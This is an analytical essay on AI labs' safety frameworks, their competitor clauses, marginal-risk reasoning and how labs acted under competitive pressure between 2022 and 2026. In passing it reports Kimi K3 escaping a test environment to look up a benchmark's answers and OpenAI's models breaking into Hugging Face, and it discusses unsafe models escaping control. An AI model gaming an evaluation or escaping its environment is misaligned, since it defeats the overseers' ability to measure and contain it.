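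An earlier American survey experiment, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, also suggests that talk of a race has little effect on the public. Most of the messages it tested about an AI arms race did little to change people's policy preferences, and the one exception made them less supportive of investing more in military AI. Answering a survey has no real consequences, and voters might feel differently after a real Chinese breakthrough. But if ordinary people and senior politicians do respond so differently to the prospect of falling behind, experiments on the public are a poor guide to what ministries will do.

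## Safety promises written to depend on competitors

Some labs' safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which are passages that make a lab's duties depend on what its rivals do or how advanced they are. These clauses partly describe what a lab's board would do if the lab fell behind, which experiments on volunteers can't show.

Some clauses depend on a lab's position in the race. For example, a lab might promise to be especially careful while it is well ahead, and drop the promise once a rival gets close. Others depend on rivals' safeguards, so a lab may relax a precaution if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without it. Only the first kind makes it policy to loosen commitments when falling behind. A clause about safeguards can apply whether a lab is a year ahead or a year behind, so it is closer to the idea that labs copy each other.

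### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix of commitments for three scenarios.

In the first case, Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

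This ties caution to the size of the lead, as the basic race model does. But the duty can end while Anthropic is still ahead, and nothing in the scenario gets looser as the company falls from level with its competitors to a year behind them. The evidence therefore fits the view that close races loosen commitments at least as well as the view that falling behind does.

The standard of evidence also favors proceeding over waiting. Anthropic's duty to wait begins only when it has "clear evidence" of a lead, but ends if it no longer believes it has one. Because the top American labs are so hard to rank, Anthropic could be several months ahead and still lack that evidence.

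In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and to delay until it can, even if it is behind. But the promise no longer applies if even one competitor falls short of that standard. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting it, there would be only a 33% chance that all five did.

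In the third case, a competitor has adopted a precaution that works significantly better than Anthropic's own and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. This is the only one of the three cases that doesn't require anyone to have a highly capable model.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or until the lead goes |
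| Rivals are close, and there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk | To delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |
| A rival has a better precaution that is affordable to copy | To make a significant effort to match it |

The situation in the third row may turn out to be the most common. In such cases, Anthropic is free to pause, as it spelled out in April 2026, but isn't required to. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

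Both promises to delay also depend on what counts as highly capable. Under Anthropic's current definition, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in a year.

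Anthropic has already revised this definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the test as whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The newer test compares progress with the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, whichever is higher. In July, Anthropic added that AI tools would not count if they only kept progress from slowing down. It says the threshold has been hard to define, which is believable, but being able to redefine the threshold also lets the company postpone the duty it triggers.

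In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the policy's "fundamental design principle", so he puts less weight than usual on its exact wording. If he is right, the scenarios are better evidence of how Anthropic thinks about competition than of what it will do.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's clause depends on rivals' safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first meet four conditions:

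- It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The framework also requires OpenAI to share information that supports the last of these. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, among other points, when it appeared.

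OpenAI's own rank doesn't affect whether it can consider weakening its safeguards. Suppose it has kept strong filters for a year on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A lab far behind then matches that model's capability and publishes its own model's weights with no protection. OpenAI could now consider weakening its filters, although its lead has not shrunk. Because nobody can recall published weights, this reason for weakening the filters would never go away.

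OpenAI's original 2023 framework had no such passage, so adding one loosened the company's commitments on paper. There is no sign that OpenAI has used it. Under the second condition, any proper use would leave a public record. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's August account of changes to its safeguards, describes only changes that made them stricter.

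The clause apparently still stood in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate framework for complying with California and European law, but called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of that document dates from 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Preparedness Framework to the company's new model and linked to the April 2025 version. At the end of that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to set down its new practices.

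### Clauses at other companies

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research centre GovAI, compared safety frameworks as they stood in October 2025. It found that, of the thirteen organisations that had one, at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a framework but is not among the six.

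Anthropic's clause at that time was about rivals' safeguards. Its 2023 policy had allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The policy became less strict in October 2024. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another actor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 replaced this with the scenarios about leads and rivals.

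Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower clause allowing it to lower the security around a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Whether a lab can meet this condition depends partly on its competitive position. A lab whose best model is no better than its rivals' can meet it with that model, while a lab well ahead can meet it only with its weaker models.

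Meta's framework of February 2025 had a similar effect. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so a model might not count as critical if a rival already offered the same dangerous ability. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied this rule, and Meta has since revised the document.

Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

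| Company | What the clause depends on | What follows | Role of the company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A clear lead with a highly capable model | It must delay until the risk is contained or the lead goes | Decisive |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Strong protection at every close rival | It must match them, and delay if necessary | Small |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival at a danger threshold without equivalent protection | It could lower its own protection | None |
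| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own, on four conditions | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models that are as capable and less secure | It may lower a model's security | Partial |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | The model may avoid the critical rating | Partial |
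| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | How much the model adds to existing tools | The model may avoid a high-risk rating | Partial, if the tools include rivals' models |

The clauses in the last three rows give a trailing lab lighter duties without any change to its policy. As rivals release better models, the trailing lab's own model adds less to what people can already get, so the lab could end up with weaker safeguards than the leaders even if nobody there minded being behind. Anyone testing whether labs loosen commitments when they believe they are behind has to separate this built-in effect from decisions labs make because they fear losing.

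### How small additions become a large risk

Most of these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Total, or absolute, risk also includes the existing risk. Marginal risk is often easier to measure because researchers can compare what people do with and without a model but have little evidence about how often AI will cause a catastrophe.

Whether competitors' releases can affect a safety test depends on the test's baseline. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, one test for biological and chemical risk is how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's latest release can't lower the score. If the baseline is instead whatever competitors offer today, every careless release makes the next model look safer.

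Suppose two labs each have a model with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the risks add up to 2%. Each lab considers a change small if it raises the current total by no more than a tenth. Lab A drops an expensive precaution, and the total rises to 2.2%. Lab B then does the same, measuring its change against the new total, and the labs continue to take turns.

| Changes so far | Lab A's risk | Lab B's risk | Total |
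|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 1.20% | 1.00% | 2.20% |
| 2 | 1.20% | 1.22% | 2.42% |
| 3 | 1.44% | 1.22% | 2.66% |
| 4 | 1.44% | 1.49% | 2.93% |
| 8 | 2.09% | 2.20% | 4.29% |

After four changes each, the risk has more than doubled, although every change passed the test. If the labs had measured from the original 2%, they would have had to stop after the first.

OpenAI's fourth condition would prevent this exchange, because Lab A's first change would make it less protective than Lab B. But the condition doesn't help much when a third lab is careless. Suppose Lab C's model carries a 5% risk, so that the total starts at 7%. Labs A and B can now take turns weakening their safeguards and still be safer than Lab C. After seven changes, each raising the total by a tenth, the total is 13.6%, nearly double, with Lab A at 4.8% and Lab B at 3.8%.

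Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" effect. They also warn of a faster version, in which one lab defects and many others lower their safeguards at once, so that the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. An organisation that monitored the total risk from all labs could catch either problem, which a lab looking only at the risk it adds might miss.

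Anthropic has adopted rules that would make a series of small increases in risk easier to notice, though they set no limit on the total. If the company judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its published report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must both approve the report.

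### When a rival's carelessness makes a safeguard pointless

Marginal-risk reasoning is sometimes right. If a terrorist can already get everything they need from one model, adding filters to another equally capable model may achieve little. Williams and colleagues argue that this holds only if bad actors know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal may use the most famous chatbot, and models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination.

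The reasoning is weaker for accidents. If a model gives harmful medical advice or encourages a suicidal user, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, whatever other companies sell. It is weaker still for loss of control. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing a second could double the chance that one escapes, and two escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

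Even when the conditions hold, a lab has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Labs struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection because it could not yet determine whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A rival may publicly exaggerate what its model can do, and outsiders may be unable to see some of its precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, which suggests that labs could make better comparisons if they cooperated.

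A lab's mistakes about its rivals are unlikely to be random. A lab under competitive pressure has a reason to overestimate its rival's model and underestimate its rival's safeguards, since both errors let it drop a burdensome precaution. Labs that think they are losing could therefore use a clause more often even if its wording has nothing to do with who is ahead. If labs do loosen commitments when they believe they are behind, trailing labs should invoke such clauses sooner than leaders on the same evidence.

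Other industries rarely accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could not persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they find is biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if many already do. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their models with open models when deciding how well to secure them, but it is unclear whether companies can do the same for other safeguards.

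A company that used its clause might also be easier to sue. Adding a safeguard and later removing it would show that the company knew about the danger. And in some places, a court can hold a company liable even if others would have caused the same harm. In the brief's example, a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. No single mine's precautions would have saved the worker, but some courts would hold all five responsible. This legal risk gives labs a reason not to use these clauses, even if they are behind competitors.

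### The collective-action defence

Anthropic argues that unconditional promises can make the world less safe. Its earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other labs did. Anthropic says that if it paused while less careful labs went ahead, those labs would set the pace of development and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

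This argument works only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the risk from other labs by more than its own models add. Suppose its models add 1 percentage point of risk and other labs add 6, for a total of 7. Without Anthropic's research and example, the risk from other labs might rise to 8 points, in which case the world is safer if Anthropic continues, or only to 6.5, in which case it is safer if Anthropic stops. Nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer to the truth, and people inside it have a strong interest in believing the higher one.

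The race models described earlier don't settle this either. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down on its own, the others ease off too, which is the opposite of what Anthropic fears. But the model assumes that all labs are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument relies on some being less careful than others.

The timing of the change is harder to defend. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it described, in which it would pause while others continued without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". Its previous policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a careless rival reached a danger threshold, so it could have kept its promise to pause and used that exception if needed. Preparing early may still be sensible, but the collective-action problem alone does not explain why the old exception was not enough.

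The defence is also much stronger for long pauses than for precautions that hardly slow a lab down. A lab may lose its place if it stops training for a year, but not if it keeps a filter against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's policy mostly reflects this difference. The company promises to maintain or improve its current protections against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's clause does not make this distinction, so it could apply to safeguards that hardly slow the company down as well as to those that do.

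A lab that sincerely wants everyone to be careful, but can't go first without falling behind, should support rules that bind its rivals too. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide whether each frontier developer has made an adequate case for safety. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It adopted its clause in April 2025, a month after asking the White House for relief from state AI laws, which were among the few rules that could have bound its competitors. By autumn 2026 it had moved closer to what the defence implies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for labs to pace development together, with governments changing their incentives and helping to monitor them. OpenAI has also said it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development.

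OpenAI has also shown that a leading lab can accept some delay and expense on its own. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. OpenAI did not make any of these steps conditional on its rivals doing the same. But the company was responding to an embarrassing breach, and two weeks is much less than the several months that usually separate the leading labs from their closest Chinese competitors. The episode is good evidence that a lab can pause briefly by itself, but weak evidence that it could pause long enough to lose its lead.

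## What labs did when they believed they were losing ground

Competitor clauses describe what a lab may do if its rivals catch up or cut corners, but how labs have acted under that pressure is better evidence. Between 2022 and 2026, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Moonshot all made safety decisions that people have blamed on competition, or might have expected competition to prevent.

A lab that never made a safety promise may be just as dangerous as one that dropped its promise, but its carelessness isn't a response to falling behind unless it used to be more careful.

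### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google regarded chatbots as a "code red" threat to its search engine. Chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the two founders met executives to discuss the company's AI strategy. Companies don't usually reorganise just to influence lawmakers, so these changes are good evidence that Google believed it was behind.

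Google then planned to take more risk. In an internal presentation that reporters saw in January 2023, the company said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI. A fast-track process called the Green Lane would push the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Teams developing AI would also find ways to conduct their own reviews.

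As the claim predicts, Google became alarmed about a competitor and within weeks was planning to relax its checks in response. But the presentation described only a plan, so it doesn't show how much shorter the reviews became or whether Google released anything that the old process would have stopped. Google did move quickly, opening its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

Google loosened its internal procedures, which outsiders would normally never see. It broke no published promise. Its 2018 AI principles stayed the same, and no lab had a safety framework yet.

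Google may have changed for another reason. Its executives had been publicly cautious about adding this kind of AI to their products, and ChatGPT's success showed that the public would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes. Even a company that felt comfortably ahead might have accepted more risk after learning that. The reassigned teams and the founders' return suggest that fear of falling behind mattered more, but a company that was merely copying a rival might also have shortened its reviews.

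### Google's dropped pledge and late safety report

Google abandoned a published promise on 4 February 2025. Its 2018 principles had listed uses of AI that it would not pursue, and its new principles dropped the list. DatacenterDynamics quotes part of the old wording, which ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms".

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, defended the new principles in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for "AI leadership" (Fortune, 2025) and wrote that democracies should lead. They cited competition between countries but didn't say that Google or the United States was behind, and they could have made the same argument if they thought America was well ahead.

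The timing doesn't show why Google dropped the pledge. DeepSeek had released R1 two weeks earlier, but that was also the day of President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended, as Fortune (2025) noted in a separate report on the dropped pledge. Google also had a commercial reason to drop it, because its interest in military customers began several years before R1. The company had adopted its principles after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. By 2021, Wired was reporting that Google "cozies to the Pentagon", in an article that Senator Markey's office cited in a letter to the company.

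The pledge was also an unusual safety commitment, because it limited what customers could use AI for rather than how Google tested or secured its models. A government that wants to win a race might welcome its removal, but dropping it wouldn't help Google build a better model sooner.

Google's next lapse was in reporting its safety testing. It announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report only after people had begun using the model. These reports, usually called system cards or model cards, describe how a lab tested a model and what it found. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish them for significant new models, so the delay fell short of at least the spirit of that promise.

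However, there is no good evidence that Google felt behind at this point. Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the top of a popular public ranking. If Google rushed the release because it had a chance to lead, that would fit the close-race explanation. Google might also have been slow with the paperwork, which would be little evidence of how it viewed its rivals.

### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

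Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, pointed out that Google had declared its own over ChatGPT three years earlier.

Altman warned employees in a confidential memo. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, the company was worried about slowing traffic to ChatGPT and losing customers to Google. But Altman apparently did not think OpenAI's research was behind. *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* relays a report that Altman said the company's next reasoning model was already ahead of Gemini 3 in internal tests.

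The same article reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and brought the date forward because of competition. The model came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that it was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.2 well before Gemini 3 appeared but could still have moved the launch by a week or two.

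Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI shortened any safety step to do this. Some employees reportedly wanted a later release, but IBTimes UK describes them as wanting more time to develop the model, which isn't the same as wanting more time for safety tests. OpenAI published safety results with the model on launch day. It had reportedly cut testing time for some earlier models, but that is only a reason to suspect it did so again.

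In the memo, OpenAI told staff to put some work on hold, including advertising, which delayed a new source of income, so that they could improve ChatGPT. A lab that can free up people and computing power this way has less need to take them from safety work.

According to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January. If OpenAI's safety standards depended on how far behind it believed it was, they should have slipped in December and recovered in early 2026, but there is no public sign of either change.

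### xAI's missing safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and complained that outsiders couldn't tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. The complaint is fair, even though Barak works for a competitor that had itself published no system card for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, but xAI described Grok 4 as one.

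That description makes the case a poor fit for the claim. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release, credits the model with "new state-of-the-art performance" and says that xAI's models "push the frontier". Companies exaggerate, and xAI was a young company trying to overtake older ones, so its executives may privately have felt behind, but no statement from the time shows that they did.

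It's also hard to say that xAI loosened anything. The August document was its first model card, so not publishing one in July was no change from its earlier practice. Its one relevant promise, made when it signed the Seoul commitments, was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month and kept the promise late, releasing the finished version in August on the same day as the model card.

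xAI's framework required little of the company. It listed thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). To address the risk that a model pursues goals of its own, the framework allowed release if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that the test has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

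xAI has since done more. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sorts the behavior it tests for into three groups:

- how easily people can abuse a model
- whether the model has worrying tendencies, such as deceiving users
- whether it has abilities, such as hacking, that could do serious harm

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The version of the framework from June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), promises a full assessment of "systemic risk" at least once a year.

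New laws explain this tightening better than xAI's position in the race does. The 2025 framework is dated 31 December, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, and it uses the European Union's legal term "systemic risk". Because the law now requires a framework, xAI's rank no longer has much effect on whether it has one.

### Meta keeps its best model closed

For years, Meta published the weights of its most capable models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept theirs private. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose'*, took this as a hint that Meta might publish less.

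Meta was behind at the time and acted as if it knew. It had just hired Alexandr Wang as its chief AI officer in a deal reportedly worth about $15 billion. It also set up an expensive new team to get "back into the high-stakes AI race" (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). A year later, Fortune (2026) still described Meta as struggling to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

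Meta kept the weights private when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, which was more careful than we would expect if trailing labs loosen their standards. Alexandr Wang said that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly for biological risks, according to Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. That is consistent with Wang's account, because Meta can monitor and block users of its own assistant but not people who have downloaded the weights.

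Meta also revised its safety framework that month. The new version adds tests for loss of control and applies to both open and closed models, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta promised to publish reports on its test results, the reasons for its release decisions and the limitations it had yet to fix. These are real additions, but Meta has also retreated from its pledge to pause.

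Meta may also have had commercial reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed. After spending billions of dollars to catch up, it may not have wanted to give the model's weights to competitors, and any safety benefit could have been a side effect. Even so, a lab that was clearly behind became more careful, which is the opposite of what we would expect if falling behind led labs to loosen their safety commitments.

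### Meta publishes weights again

Meta's caution lasted about a year. On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg announced in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon". The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. In October, it released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

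Competition was one of Zuckerberg's stated reasons. Chinese labs led in open-weight models, and Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 weeks earlier. Zuckerberg wrote that foreign labs had several advantages in open models, that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American releases by a month could put the country's leadership at risk. He also wrote that if American labs got more than a few months ahead, taking more time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions". This resembles the basic race model, in which a bigger lead allows more safety, but Zuckerberg was writing about America's lead, which Meta didn't hold.

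But the essay also gives a reason unrelated to rivals: Meta's new AI team was now operating. Meta also added a safeguard as it opened up, under which its independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Zuckerberg did not want to be the "sole decision-maker". *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) also describes the change as conditional.

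Meta says that Muse Spark Open had extra safety training and met the thresholds in its framework. If that training solved the problem Wang described in the spring, Meta applied the same standard and got a different result. But Meta also invites developers to train the model further, which can remove safeguards, so it's unclear whether Meta lowered its standards or met them.

### Moonshot removes hacking data

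The Chinese lab Moonshot AI is the clearest case of a company that said it was behind and still gave up some capability for safety. In *Kimi K3*, the announcement of its July 2026 model, the company admits that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" and names Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Companies rarely admit this when they launch a model, so Moonshot probably believed it.

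K3 also had weak protection against misuse. In American and British tests published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

While training the successor, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at hacking as training continued, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

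Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defenses switched on. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%, so the failure rate doubled. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a competing open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts therefore moved Moonshot from ahead of DeepSeek to behind it.

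However, the original K3 scored only 33.3%. K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than the model it replaced, and anyone can download it. Moonshot made the new model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but it is still more dangerous than the old one.

Moonshot's reason for the cuts also depends on its position relative to competitors. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro as still weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This reasoning works much like a competitor clause based on marginal risk, so it would limit Moonshot mainly if the company were ahead.

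Pressure from the US and Chinese governments may help explain why Moonshot became more careful while it was behind. In July, the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, K3 drew attention for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the release of K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls that would cover AI tools for writing malware and finding vulnerabilities. The draft was probably published too late to cause the cuts, because Moonshot had to remove the data before or during training, but the company may have known it was coming. If so, government pressure can outweigh any temptation to loosen safety commitments that comes with being behind.

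### How the episodes compare

Splitting Google's and Meta's records by date gives eight episodes. They are not a random sample. Reporters write about panicked memos and missing safety reports but have little reason to write about a trailing lab that keeps testing as before, so cases where a trailing lab loosened its commitments should be easier to find than cases where it didn't.

| Episode | Did the lab think it was behind? | What changed | Did it abandon a promise? | Does it fit the claim? |
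|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2022 to early 2023 | Yes, in chatbots | It planned faster reviews and more risk | No | Yes |
| Google, February 2025 | No clear evidence | It dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Yes | Unclear |
| Google, spring 2025 | No clear evidence | It published a safety report late | No, but it kept one late | Unclear |
| xAI, July 2025 | No clear evidence | It released Grok 4 without a safety report | No, it had never published one | Unclear |
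| OpenAI, December 2025 | Yes for customers, apparently not for research | It brought a release forward, with no known safety cut | None known | Unclear |
| Meta, July 2025 to April 2026 | Yes | It kept its best model closed and added tests | Not by doing this | No |
| Meta, August to October 2026 | Yes, at least in open models | It published weights again, with a new role for its board | No | Unclear |
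| Moonshot, October 2026 | Yes | It removed hacking data from training | No | No |

One episode fits the claim, two do not, and five are unclear. The one that fits is Google's response to ChatGPT, which involved internal reviews rather than a published commitment. Google was also the only lab in these episodes that plainly abandoned a published promise, in February 2025, but there is no good evidence that it thought it was behind at the time.

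## What labs did at or near the front

Testing the claim also requires looking at labs at the front, because if they loosen their commitments just as readily, falling behind can't be the main reason for loosening. OpenAI and Anthropic have been at or near the front for most of the time since 2023. Both loosened commitments while in that position between 2024 and early 2026, and both held models back later in 2026.

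### OpenAI shortens its tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process". A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to finish the tests, though it was a bad way to run them. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

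The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's event, and that a further analysis after the release found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The assessment OpenAI published in August rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, barely above low, and OpenAI's framework allowed the release of medium-risk models. OpenAI therefore seems to have followed its written rules but given its staff too little time to apply them properly.

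OpenAI was narrowly ahead when it did this. GPT-4 had been the leading model for a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on a popular public ranking in March 2024, but OpenAI was back in first place by April. OpenAI seems to have rushed to keep its lead.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from several months, and that the newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its process more efficient. That is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score, but automation helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

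In early 2025, Altman thought OpenAI was ahead but that its lead was shrinking. On 31 January, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote in a public Q&A on Reddit that OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". Earlier that week he had said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward in response to its new competitor. These remarks are unusually good evidence of how OpenAI saw its position that spring, because he made them more than two months before the company revised its safety framework and wasn't asking lawmakers for anything at the time.

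OpenAI published the revised framework on 15 April 2025 and released its next reasoning model, o3, the following day. Besides adding the competitor clause, the revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation through its rules for users. The revision also gave automated tests a larger role so that testing could keep up with more frequent releases.

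Technical progress, rather than fear of a rival, could explain the more frequent releases. By 2025, labs could improve a model substantially with further training instead of building a new one from scratch, so a model might have been replaced before a six-month test was finished. But this doesn't explain the competitor clause, and Altman had said that competition was bringing releases forward. The close-race explanation fits these changes better than the claim that labs loosen commitments when they believe they are falling behind.

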